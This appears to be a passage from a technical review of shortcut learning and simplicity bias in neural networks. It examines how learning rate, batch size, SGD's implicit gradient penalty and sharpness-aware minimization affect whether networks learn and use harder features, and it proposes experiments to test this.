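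Barsbey and colleagues rescale each curve in their main graphs, which hides the size of the effect. Their supplement gives the lowest and highest accuracy each network reached across the learning rates.

| Data | Conflicting examples | Network | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 2.5% | fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured MNIST | 2.5% | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
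| Coloured MNIST | 2.5% | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | 2.5% | fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Double MNIST | 2.5% | ResNet-50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 25% | fully connected | 0.001–0.01 | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 10% | ResNet-18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 10% | ResNet-50 | 0.005–0.1 | 23.3% | 34.4% |
| Parity | 10% | fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 55.3% | 85.7% |

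Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, and on the two digit datasets the larger networks gained far more than the fully connected one. On MNIST-CIFAR, the learning rate made no real difference to the fully connected network, although Barsbey and colleagues gave it more conflicting examples and varied its rate only tenfold. They also trained a Swin Transformer image model, pretrained on ImageNet, on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

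These gains are large, but most of the networks did not have extreme simplicity bias to begin with. Even the worst ResNet-50 on MNIST-CIFAR scored 23.3%, more than twice the score the digit alone would give. Only the parity network, at its worst learning rate, came close to relying entirely on the shortcut.

The effect also appeared with Adam and with learning rates that fell during training. Training until the loss was below 0.00001 hardly changed the results, so stopping too early does not explain how the networks trained at small rates behaved. The learning rate seems to matter most in the first steps. On ordinary CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 got almost the full benefit of a rate of 0.1 even when the rate fell to 0.001 within the first 1,000 steps, or two passes through the data.

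### Comparison with other settings

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings of ResNet-18, one at a time. These included L1 and L2 penalties, which discourage large weights, and focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples the network already classifies confidently. They also tested adaptive SAM, a variant of sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights around which the loss stays low. The table gives the highest accuracy each setting reached.

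| Setting varied | Coloured MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| L1 penalty | 90.3% | 46.1% | 95.9% |
| L2 penalty | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| Adaptive SAM | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
| High learning rate with L2 penalty | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

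A high learning rate has little advantage here, except over focal loss and adaptive SAM on MNIST-CIFAR. Barsbey and colleagues argue for high rates because of their combined benefits, since networks trained this way also keep more of their accuracy when many of their units are removed.

The similar results for learning rate, momentum and batch size may have a common cause, since some of these settings have much the same effect. With momentum of 0.99, a steady gradient eventually moves the weights 100 times as far per step as it would without momentum. Smaller batches make the steps noisier. The supplement apparently lists batch size as its reciprocal, which would mean the batches ranged from 100 examples down to 3.

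### How confident mistakes change the gradient

Barsbey and colleagues argue that networks learn the shortcut first at any learning rate. Large steps then make the weights and output scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confident about every example, including the conflicting ones, which it gets wrong. The losses on these conflicting examples become so large that they dominate the gradient.

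Take 1,000 training examples, 25 of them conflicting, and a network that uses only the shortcut. Suppose it gives a score of size $s$ in favour of whichever class the shortcut indicates. With the logistic loss, each example contributes

$$\text{shortcut right: } \log(1+e^{-s}),\qquad \text{shortcut wrong: } \log(1+e^{s})$$

The gradients with respect to the score have sizes $1/(1+e^{s})$ and $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The table shows how much the 25 conflicting examples contribute to the total loss and to the summed size of these gradients.

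| Score size $s$ | Share of loss | Share of gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 30.1% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 61.7% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 58.3% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 79.2% |

Barsbey and colleagues prove a general version. If all the scores grow by a factor $k$, the loss on a wrong answer grows roughly in proportion to $k$, while the loss on a right answer shrinks like $e^{-\alpha k}$, where $\alpha$ is the right answer's original margin. The ratio of the first loss to the second therefore grows like $k e^{\alpha k}$.

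This doesn't fully explain why the learning rate matters. In the example, the total loss is lowest at $s=\log 39$, or about 3.7, where the conflicting examples supply half of the gradient. Even tiny steps would therefore bring a network that could use only the shortcut to this point, and it would stay there. Large steps can overshoot the point, but what happens next may matter more. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that networks trained at small learning rates memorize the conflicting examples and keep the shortcut, whereas large gradients disrupt the parts of the network that use it. The proof doesn't cover this stage because it assumes that the network is still following the shortcut.

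Their measurements give the idea some support. Across learning rates, accuracy had a strong positive correlation with the highest share of the loss that conflicting examples reached during training, but the learning rate could drive both. They also followed individual units on Coloured MNIST. At a learning rate of 0.1, units that responded mostly to the digit after about ten steps nearly always still did at the end, while units that responded mostly to colour often changed. By the end, 85.9% of the units responded mostly to the digit, compared with 55.4% at a learning rate of 0.001.

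Another proposed explanation is that large learning rates keep a network from reaching the maximum-margin solution, which makes its losses more equal across examples. On two datasets, Barsbey and colleagues found that higher learning rates made the losses less equal. On Double MNIST, the average loss on ordinary examples was about 1% of the loss on conflicting examples at a low learning rate, but less than 0.001% at a high one.

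Confident mistakes explain the L2 results less easily. An L2 penalty keeps weights small, which should keep scores small too, yet it raised accuracy almost as much as a large learning rate did. A likely reason is that the penalty also makes conflicting examples harder to memorize, so they keep producing gradients. Confident mistakes may be just one of several ways to give those examples more influence.

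### Redundant data and ambiguous examples

Without conflicting examples, this mechanism cannot operate. Every increase in the score reduces the loss on every example, and at $s=5$ each example's gradient is about a fortieth of its size at $s=1$. Large steps would only make the gradients vanish sooner. They could even strengthen the bias, because the network would have less time to learn the harder feature.

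The mechanism may also need a particular kind of conflicting example. Shah and colleagues' noisy-linear data has 5% conflicting examples, but training across the 180-setting grid, which included large learning rates and small batches, didn't make the networks use the slabs.

The position of the conflicting examples could explain why. The linear coordinate has an average size of 0.55 in a clean example but only 0.05 in a conflicting one. Suppose the score is proportional to this coordinate and a typical clean example scores 5. A typical conflicting example then scores 0.45 in favour of the wrong class. Its loss is about 0.95, compared with 5.0 if it scored 5 for the wrong class.

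These conflicting examples also do little to reduce the linear weight. The gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, which is eleven times smaller in a typical conflicting example than in a typical clean one. The linear feature is ambiguous in these examples rather than strongly misleading, so larger steps don't turn them into strong evidence against it.

This is an inference, because neither Shah and colleagues nor Barsbey and colleagues compare the two kinds of conflicting example. One could test it by giving 5% of the examples an ordinary linear value with the wrong sign and repeating the grid search. If large learning rates then made the network use the slabs, the position of the noisy points would probably explain the original failure.

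### Batch size and the gradient penalty

*Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* (Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues, 2026) found that SGD reduces reliance on shortcuts, and does so more with larger learning rates and smaller batches. Gradient descent on the whole training set did not reduce this reliance and may even increase it. The paper's explanation builds on *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021), which showed that taking steps of finite size is like adding a penalty to the loss.

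The penalty arises because each step slightly changes the gradient for the next one. Suppose an epoch has two batches, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and second-derivative matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$ at the starting weights $w_0$. After the first step, the second batch's gradient is about $g_2-\eta H_2g_1$, so the weights after both steps are approximately

$$w_0-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_2g_1$$

Averaging over the two possible orders of the batches turns the last term into

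$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}(H_2g_1+H_1g_2)=\frac{\eta^2}{2}(H_1+H_2)(g_1+g_2)-\frac{\eta^2}{4}\nabla\big(\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2\big)$$

Infinitely small steps on the ordinary loss would also produce the first part, but not the second, which pushes the weights towards places where each batch has a small gradient.

The same argument works for any number of batches. If the training set is much larger than a batch, SGD on average follows gradient flow on approximately

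$$\tilde L(w)=L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(w)\|^2+\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\Gamma(w)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, and $\Gamma$ is the average squared distance between each example's gradient and the mean gradient. The last term penalizes differences between the examples' gradients. It grows as the learning rate rises or the batch size falls, and it is zero for full-batch gradient descent.

A shortcut creates this kind of disagreement because conflicting examples reduce the model's reliance on it while the others increase it. Mirzaie and colleagues analyze this on a simple dataset also used in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (2020). Each input is $(y, cz)$, where $y$ is the label, +1 or −1. The shortcut $z$ equals $y$ except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, where it has the opposite sign. The factor $c>1$ makes the shortcut larger than the reliable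 feature. The classifier is linear and trained with an exponential loss, $e^{-yf(x)}$.

Take $c=2$ and $\lambda=5\%$, and compare two sets of weights with the same loss.

| Weight on reliable feature | Weight on shortcut | Loss | Disagreement $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.014 |
| 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.135 | 0.161 |

The weights that use the shortcut reach the same loss with a smaller total size than those that use the reliable feature, so ordinary training tends to favour them. But their gradients differ between examples by about 12 times as much, so SGD's extra penalty favours the reliable feature.

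A summary of *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* on the website Paper Notes gives the resulting theorems. For a large shortcut and enough data, full-batch gradient descent increases the shortcut's weight by at least a constant times $\eta\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)}$. With SGD, the change is at most

$$\eta\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)}\left(C_1-C_2\frac{c}{B}\right)$$

plus smaller terms, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. A small enough batch makes the bracket negative, so the shortcut's weight falls.

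Both main effects disappear when $\lambda=0$. All the examples then push the weights in exactly the same direction, so there is no disagreement to penalize. Fully redundant images differ in other ways, so the penalty could still affect training on them. But once a network has fitted all of them using only the digit, its loss and gradient are almost zero, and so is the penalty. As Smith and colleagues note, the penalty does not change which solutions are best for networks that can fit all the training data exactly.

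The theory is also less reliable at large learning rates. Smith and colleagues assume that the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch is small. Barsbey and colleagues trained on 60,000 Coloured MNIST images in batches of 100, which gives 600 batches per epoch, so at a learning rate of 0.1 this product is 60.

Still, Smith and colleagues found that the penalty can matter in practice. When they added it to the loss and trained on CIFAR-10 with a small learning rate, test accuracy rose. The best penalty strength was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate without the added penalty. They did not study shortcuts, but their method could separate the penalty's effect from other effects of large steps.

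### Results across batch sizes

Paper Notes also lists the worst-group accuracy that Mirzaie and colleagues reported on five image datasets with 5% conflicting examples. Each entry is the best result across six learning rates. Domino appears to be a dataset of stacked images like MNIST-CIFAR.

| Data | Batches of 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 67.5% | 68.4% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% | 64.7% |
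| Domino | 59.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| Waterbirds | 79.7% | 77.7% | 73.2% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| CelebA | 46.0% | 51.9% | 45.3% | 40.5% | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10 with a shortcut | 80.1% | 78.9% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 76.3% | 77.9% |

The evidence is strongest on Domino and Waterbirds, where batches of 8 beat batches of 256 by 15.9 and 11.5 points. On CelebA, the gap is only one point, and results for the batch sizes in between go up and down. The other two datasets show small gains. Smaller batches mean more steps in each pass through the data, which may account for some of the difference.

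Mirzaie and colleagues also trained language models with different batch sizes at a fixed learning rate. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 60.7% with batches of 8 and 53.7% with batches of 128, while average accuracy stayed at about 92%, so larger batches seem to have specifically increased reliance on the shortcut. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell by only 1.6 points between batches of 8 and 256, and average accuracy fell by 2.8, so larger batches may have made training worse overall.

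As the learning rate increased, worst-group accuracy kept rising after average accuracy had levelled off, and then both fell as training became unstable. Networks with a smaller measured penalty at the end of training had higher worst-group accuracy.

*The Silent Helper* concludes that stronger implicit regularization, from larger learning rates or smaller batches, raises worst-group accuracy by more than the gain in general accuracy would explain. *On the Potential of the Four-Point Model* analyses learning speed in the same simple setting and finds that small batches help a network learn the reliable feature faster. Both papers study data with a spurious correlation, so neither provides evidence that small batches help when every feature is perfect.

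### Training on each example once

These experiments mostly repeat the same training examples many times, whereas large language models usually train on most of their text only once. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of training in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, using ResNet-18 on five million synthetic CIFAR-like images, a convolutional network on ImageNet, and a small GPT-2 model on web text.

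Vyas and colleagues found that small batches eventually reached a lower test loss than large ones when examples were repeated, but that in single-pass training, large batches did better after any given number of steps. For ImageNet, they imitated a single pass with ten passes over altered images. When they switched a small-batch run to large batches partway through, its loss quickly dropped and then followed the curve of a run that used large batches from the start. Networks trained with different batch sizes also gave similar outputs once the noise levels matched.

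This suggests that batch noise in a single pass makes training less efficient but doesn't lead to a different kind of solution. Smith and colleagues derived their penalty for a single epoch, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty matters in every setting. One possible explanation is that small batches help in repeated training partly by making memorization harder, which would be unnecessary when each example appears only once.

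Vyas and colleagues varied batch size rather than learning rate, though, and did not measure reliance on shortcuts. Average loss can hide a difference that affects only a rare group. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model of single-pass training, doubling the learning rate halves the time needed to learn the harder feature but leads to the same result. Repeating Mirzaie and colleagues' comparison with an unlimited supply of fresh examples would show whether small batches reduce shortcut reliance in that setting too.

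### Large steps without conflicting examples

Large steps might also help by keeping a network from settling on the first feature that fits the data. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove such a result, without requiring conflicting examples, in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*. In their simplest case, a network with one hidden layer trains on a single example that contains a strong feature, with large values, and a weak one, with small values. They use a squared loss, which penalizes the output for overshooting the label as well as for falling short of it.

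A version with one hidden unit shows how this works. Take a positive example, whose label is 1, and let $p$ and $q$ be the unit's responses to the strong and weak features. The unit squares its responses, so while $q$ is small the output $f$ is about $p^2$. One step of gradient descent changes the responses to

$$p\leftarrow p\,[1+h(1-f)],\qquad q\leftarrow q\,[1+rh(1-f)]$$

Here $h$ is proportional to the learning rate, and $r$ is the squared ratio of the weak feature's size to the strong one's. In Lu and colleagues' main simulation, the weak feature has size 0.4 and the strong one has size 2, so $r=1/25$.

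With very small steps, $f$ rises smoothly to 1 and both responses stop changing. By the time $p$ has grown a hundredfold, $q$ has grown by only about 20%, so the network fits the example almost entirely with the strong feature.

If $h$ is greater than 1, the output can't settle at 1. At $h=1.2$, which corresponds to the large learning rate in the simulation, it eventually alternates between about 1.30 and 0.53. The strong response is multiplied by 0.64 after each high output and by 1.56 after each low one, so it returns to the same value every two steps. For the weak response, the two factors are 0.986 and 1.022, so it grows by about 0.8% every two steps and is a hundred times larger after about 1,200 steps.

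Lu and colleagues prove that this growth continues until the weak feature contributes substantially to the output, but they assume the oscillation persists. They extend the result to many examples, a small share of which lack the strong feature. Those examples don't contradict the strong feature, but they keep the weak feature from being fully redundant. In a simulation with 16 examples, two of them without the strong feature, the network learned the weak feature with a learning rate of 1.2 but not with 0.1.

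It is unclear whether this could overcome extreme simplicity bias, because the two features differ in strength, not in the complexity of the boundary they need. The argument also depends on the squared loss. With cross-entropy, raising the correct score always reduces the loss on an example, so there is no target to overshoot. Training can still become unstable at large learning rates, but this argument doesn't show that the instability would help the weaker feature.

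A learning-rate sweep on fully redundant data would test the idea directly. Dragutinović and colleagues came closest with their digit-and-pixel images, but they used their sweep to choose the best rate for each optimizer, so it doesn't show how reliance changes with the rate. One could train networks on redundant MNIST-CIFAR with cross-entropy and with squared loss, raise the learning rate until training diverges, and check whether scrambling the photographs changes the raw scores. If confident mistakes or disagreement between examples explain the benefit of large steps, the networks should keep ignoring the photographs. If oscillation is enough, the networks trained with squared loss should start to use the photographs once their outputs swing around the targets.

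## Is the harder feature missing, or learned and unused? The evidence from SAM

A network whose output ignores the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR may still encode them. This matters in practice because a new last layer can use a feature the network already encodes but can't supply a missing one. Springer and colleagues argue that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) makes networks learn redundant features that SGD neglects, but their evidence comes from probes, which test whether a network encodes a feature, not whether its output relies on it.

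### How SAM changes the update

Each SAM update has two steps. The first moves the weights a fixed distance $\rho$ uphill, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The second computes the gradient at that shifted point and applies it to the original weights:

$$\tilde w=w+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(\tilde w)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the current batch. SAM was originally designed to find flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Researchers disagree about whether flatness explains SAM's good results. Springer and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they develop on a toy task.

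Each example in the task has four coordinates. The first two place it on a straight line, with one class on each side of the centre. The other two place it on one of two intertwined spirals, one per class. Either feature alone gives the label. The network converts each feature separately into a number, $\Phi_e$ for the easy line and $\Phi_h$ for the hard spiral, and its output is $f=v_e\Phi_e+v_h\Phi_h$. No probe is needed, because the sign of $\Phi_h$ already gives a prediction based on the spiral alone. Springer and colleagues also simplified SAM so that the uphill step shifts only the last-layer weights $v_e$ and $v_h$, while the downhill step still updates every weight.

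SGD and this simplified SAM both classified the examples perfectly. But SGD learned the spiral poorly, while the error of $\Phi_h$ fell as $\rho$ increased. So in this task, the harder feature is largely missing after SGD.

The explanation comes from the gradient for the earlier weights $\theta$. With the logistic loss, example $i$ contributes

$$-y_i\,\lambda_i\,\big(v_e\nabla_\theta\Phi_e+v_h\nabla_\theta\Phi_h\big),\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_i f(x_i)}}$$

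The factor $\lambda_i$ is the example's influence, which is close to zero once the network classifies that example confidently. The weights $v_e$ and $v_h$ act as separate learning rates for the two features. SAM computes all of these from the shifted weights.

An invented batch contains two positive examples, with $v_e=1$, $v_h=0.5$ and $\rho=0.5$. For example A, $\Phi_e=4$ and $\Phi_h=-0.5$, so the line predicts the correct label and the spiral predicts the wrong one. For example B, $\Phi_e=2$ and $\Phi_h=0.5$.

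| Quantity in the gradient | SGD | SAM, last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the line | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the spiral | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Influence of A | 0.023 | 0.142 |
| Influence of B | 0.095 | 0.227 |

The uphill step mostly reduces the weight on the line, because that is the feature supporting the correct answers. As a result, the network learns the spiral at 87% of the line's rate, up from 50%, and example A's share of the total influence rises from 19% to 39%. The network can learn the most about the spiral from A, but A has little influence under SGD because the line already classifies it well.

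Springer and colleagues added each of the two effects to SGD separately. Each reduced the spiral error by a similar amount, and together they matched the simplified SAM. The benefit faded with very large batches. On CelebA and Waterbirds, they confirmed that SAM spreads influence more evenly across examples, but they could not check the learning-rate effect there because an ordinary network doesn't keep its features separate.

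Unlike the main explanations for large learning rates, this one doesn't need conflicting examples. But SAM's uphill step has a fixed length, so it matters less as the weights grow, and the gradients eventually vanish under SAM too. So although SAM gives the network more time to learn the harder feature, that may not be enough if the feature is very hard.

The toy result also doesn't show which features the output depends on. The ratio of the actual weights, $v_h/v_e$, stayed nearly constant as $\rho$ increased. A better $\Phi_h$ would probably still make the output depend more on the spiral, but Springer and colleagues report only the spiral error.

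### Probe errors on images

Springer and colleagues then compared ordinary SAM with SGD on four image datasets, running each method four times. The table gives probe errors for the harder feature, with standard deviations. The last column shows the gap between SAM's and SGD's errors divided by the gap's standard error, calculated from those deviations. With so few runs, a ratio below about 2.5 could easily be due to chance.

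| Data | Harder feature | SGD | SAM | Gap | Gap / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | gender | 20.9% ± 0.93 | 15.1% ± 1.10 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Waterbirds | background | 21.8% ± 0.99 | 19.7% ± 2.00 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | photograph | 12.7% ± 1.05 | 10.2% ± 0.51 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| FashionMNIST-MNIST | clothing | 11.6% ± 1.93 | 10.5% ± 0.36 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The gaps on Waterbirds and FashionMNIST-MNIST are small compared with the variation between runs. The gap on CelebA is clear, but the harder feature there is gender, so SAM's largest gain is a better encoding of what most other studies treat as the shortcut. Springer and colleagues call a feature harder if SGD's probe error for it is higher, whether or not it needs a more complex boundary. The networks were trained to predict hair colour on CelebA and bird type on Waterbirds, so it isn't surprising that they encoded gender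 and background less well.

SAM also improved the easier feature on three of the four datasets. The easier feature's probe error fell from 11.7% to 7.8% on Waterbirds and from 5.8% to 0.3% on FashionMNIST-MNIST, both larger drops than for the harder feature. SAM therefore seems more likely to have improved the features overall than to have shifted learning from the easier feature to the harder one.

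CIFAR-MNIST, Springer and colleagues' name for MNIST-CIFAR, is the most relevant case. The digit and the photograph always agreed in training, and the network started from random weights. The gap is more than four standard errors, but it is only 2.5 points. SAM also had a tuning advantage, because Springer and colleagues searched over $\rho$ as well as the learning rate. It computes two gradients per update, so it used about twice as much computation over the same 20 epochs.

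### What an untrained network might score

The SGD figure on CIFAR-MNIST corresponds to a probe accuracy of 87.3%. This could mean that SGD learns the photograph but leaves it unused, or that the probe is finding information that training did not put there. Even random filters preserve a lot of information about an image, so the result should be compared with a probe of the same network before training, a baseline that Springer and colleagues do not give.

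There are reasons to think it would be high. Their network has three convolutional layers and passes its activations to the last layer without averaging over positions. If each half of the image is 32 by 32 pixels, the probe gets 4,096 numbers, and many of them depend only on the photograph. The photographs also show airplanes and cars, which are probably easier to tell apart than cars and trucks because many airplanes appear against the sky.

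The closest thing to this baseline is the digits-only network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained. With a new last layer, it classified photographs and clothing about as well as a network trained on fully redundant images. But when the lower half showed a seven or a nine, it reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with about 99% for the network trained on redundant images.

The answer therefore seems to depend on how much harder the second feature is. The network learned to tell sevens from nines, which is harder than telling zeros from ones, even though its output had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. With photographs, there is little sign that it learned anything beyond what it learned from the digits.

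Kirichenko and colleagues measured how well the features of ImageNet-pretrained networks worked before any training on the biased data. The table gives worst-group accuracy after fitting a new last layer on balanced data.

| Training before the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The biased dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

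On Waterbirds, nearly all the useful information came from ImageNet pretraining. A network trained from random weights on such a small dataset did barely better than chance, even with a new last layer. CelebA is much larger, and there the network learned most of what it needed from the biased data. High probe accuracy on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about what SGD learns when a shortcut is available. CelebA gives better evidence, but only about data where the shortcut sometimes fails.

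### What last-layer retraining adds

Even a pretrained network can encode a feature without relying on it much. In their study of last-layer retraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a pretrained network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%.

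They also found that, on Waterbirds, the score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The output thus depended on both features, and the excess weight on the background was a bias towards the shortcut but not extreme simplicity bias.

Izmailov and colleagues showed that a training method can correct a model's output without improving its encoding of the features. They compared standard training with group DRO, a method that uses group labels to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst. On Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was much higher, at 90.6% against 68.8% for standard training. With new last layers, standard training did slightly better, at 91.1% against 90.0% for group DRO. Nearly all of group DRO's advantage therefore came from how the last layer weighted the features.

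SAM may instead improve how the network encodes the harder feature without changing how much weight it gives that feature. Vasudeva and colleagues found a somewhat similar pattern for Adam on MNIST-CIFAR, with larger and more consistent gains after retraining than before it.

Later work makes retrained accuracy harder to interpret. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked why retraining can help even when the new layer's data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. They found that the benefit comes mainly from better group balance in the new layer's data, and that retraining gave no improvement over standard training when the balance was really the same. Accuracy after retraining therefore depends on the new layer's data as well as on the encoding, so two training methods are comparable only if that data has the same balance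 for both, as it does in Springer and colleagues' probes.

A new last layer can also miss information that earlier layers contain. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied digit-and-photograph images in which the photograph sets the label. They scrambled one half at a time and measured how far the outputs moved. Their measure is

$$\text{core effect}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{E_{\text{photo}}}{E_{\text{photo}}+E_{\text{digit}}}\right]$$

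where $E_{\text{photo}}$ and $E_{\text{digit}}$ are the sizes of the changes. A network with extreme simplicity bias would score 0%.

| Network | Core effect |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9% |
| Standard training, new last layer | 81.6% |
| Standard training, new attention layer and last layer | 95.2% |
| Trained with digits that don't predict the label | 95.6% |

Chew and Wang traced the shortfall after last-layer retraining to a common network design that averages each set of activations over all positions before the last layer. At a single position, an activation usually responded to either the digit or the photograph, but averaging mixed the two. An attention layer that could weight some positions more heavily than others removed nearly all of the digit's influence.

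This may also help explain why probe results on MNIST-CIFAR differ so much. Kirichenko and colleagues used a ResNet-20, a design that normally averages over positions, and found little information about the photographs in networks trained on redundant images. Springer and colleagues' network doesn't average, so their probe could read the photograph's positions directly. The 87.3% may be due as much to the architecture as to SGD.

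### How far SAM evens out learning

Springer and colleagues' toy analysis covers only the version of SAM that shifts the last layer. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for SAM applied to a whole network, though the network is small and its output weights are fixed. In its training data, every example contains a weak feature, and a share $\alpha$ also contain a strong one. Both features always point to the correct label.

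The network cubes each filter's response, so early in training a filter's alignment $a$ with a feature of strength $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to $\beta^3a^2$. For the strong feature, this rate is also multiplied by $\alpha$. SAM takes an uphill step before computing the gradient that sets these rates. The step temporarily reduces each alignment, and it reduces the alignment with the strong feature by a larger fraction.

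In one of their simulations, the features have strengths 1 and 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 0.9. If a filter is equally aligned with both features, gradient descent makes the strong one grow about 113 times as fast as the weak one. If SAM's uphill step reduces the strong alignment by 20%, the weak alignment falls by only about 0.2%, and the strong feature still grows about 72 times as fast at first. By the formula in Nguyen and colleagues' proof, SAM then changes the balance between the features as much as making the weak one 16% stronger would under gradient descent.

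The theorem is consistent with this. Gradient descent and SAM both learn the strong feature first, but at every early step the difference between alignment with the strong feature and alignment with the weak one is smaller under SAM. This is partly because SAM learns more slowly. In the simulation, alignment with the strong feature began to rise quickly after about 250 steps of gradient descent but only after about 450 steps of SAM. From about step 500, however, SAM's alignment with the weak feature was higher than gradient descent's, so slowness can't be the whole explanation.

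Nguyen and colleagues also simulated a fully redundant case, in which both features appear in every example with equal strength. The difference between the alignments was again smaller under SAM, by 0.2 to 0.3. But neither feature is harder, so this simulation tests whether SAM balances equal features, not whether it overcomes a preference for simple ones.

They do report one result that depends on a real network's output. On Waterbirds with 95% agreement between bird and background, SAM improved performance on a balanced test set by 6.21%. This is encouraging, but overall accuracy can rise without any change in reliance on the background, and the training data contained conflicting examples. The data on which Barsbey and colleagues found adaptive SAM less effective than a large learning rate also contained conflicting examples.

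### Lower rank and more features

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) found that SAM lowered the rank of layers' activations in many kinds of network, which seems to contradict the idea that SAM makes networks learn more features. They measured rank as the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in a layer's activations. In four comparisons of vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the rank with SAM was 3% to 9% lower at the last layer and 7% to 35% lower halfway through. But in MLP-Mixer, another image architecture, SAM raised the rank at one of the three depths they checked.

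The paper explains part of the effect with a small ReLU network trained on a squared loss. Each SAM update includes a term that reduces the input to every active unit, in proportion to how active the unit is. Units that help fit the data can stay active despite this term, while the inputs to other units fall below zero and those units switch off. In an experiment with 100 hidden units, SAM reduced the rank from 19 to 4, and at the largest $\rho$ only 10 units were active on any training example.

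This suggests that SAM may not preserve redundant features. On MNIST-CIFAR, a network can fit the training data without any of the units that respond to the photograph, so SAM might switch them off.

The two findings can still both be true, because rank doesn't measure the number of features a network encodes. A network might use ten directions to represent details of the digit, such as its slant and thickness, and none for the photograph. Another might use only two directions, one for the digit's class and one for the photograph's, and so encode both features with a lower rank.

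Rank can also miss a feature that a probe would find. Suppose one activation is ±1 depending on the digit and another is ±0.05 depending on the photograph. The first accounts for more than 99% of the variation, so the rank is 1. A probe can still recover both features perfectly by giving the second activation a large weight. On fully redundant images, the two activations always have the same sign, so the rank is 1 even if they are equally large.

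Andriushchenko and colleagues found that, with a suitable $\rho$, SAM's lower-rank features worked better than SGD's for classifying images from a different dataset. But the low rank doesn't seem to cause SAM's benefits. When they used a narrow layer to force a low rank on an image-and-text model, its retrieval error fell by 0.6 points in one direction and rose by 0.7 in the other. SAM reduced the two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 points.

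A real conflict could still appear at large values of $\rho$, because SAM may help the harder feature at moderate values and remove it at large ones. The strongest pruning in the small network came at $\rho=0.6$, whereas Springer and colleagues tested values only up to 0.2 on CIFAR-MNIST. Measuring rank and probe error in the same networks would show whether SAM has both effects.

### Testing reliance directly

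Springer and colleagues used redundant images but measured only encoding, while the studies that measured SAM's effect on the output used data with conflicting examples. To fill this gap, one could train networks on fully redundant MNIST-CIFAR with SGD and with SAM at a wide range of $\rho$, and compare them at the same training loss. Scrambling the photographs would show whether the raw scores depend on them. SAM may also change the overall size of the scores, so Chew and Wang's ratio would be a useful second measure. Worst-group accuracy would not be enough, because it can stay at zero while the output begins to depend on the photograph.

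A probe should test whether the same networks encode the photograph. The baselines should be the network before training and a copy trained on the digits alone. The photographs should show cars and trucks, as in the original dataset, and the comparison should include architectures with and without averaging over positions.

If SAM's probes score higher than both baselines but scrambling the photographs leaves the network's scores unchanged, the network learns a feature with SAM but doesn't use it, and fitting a new last layer to use it would still require balanced data. If scrambling changes the network's scores more as $\rho$ increases, SAM weakens extreme simplicity bias itself, without help from conflicting examples. If SGD's probes do no better than the untrained network's, the 87.3% is not evidence that SGD learned anything from the photographs.

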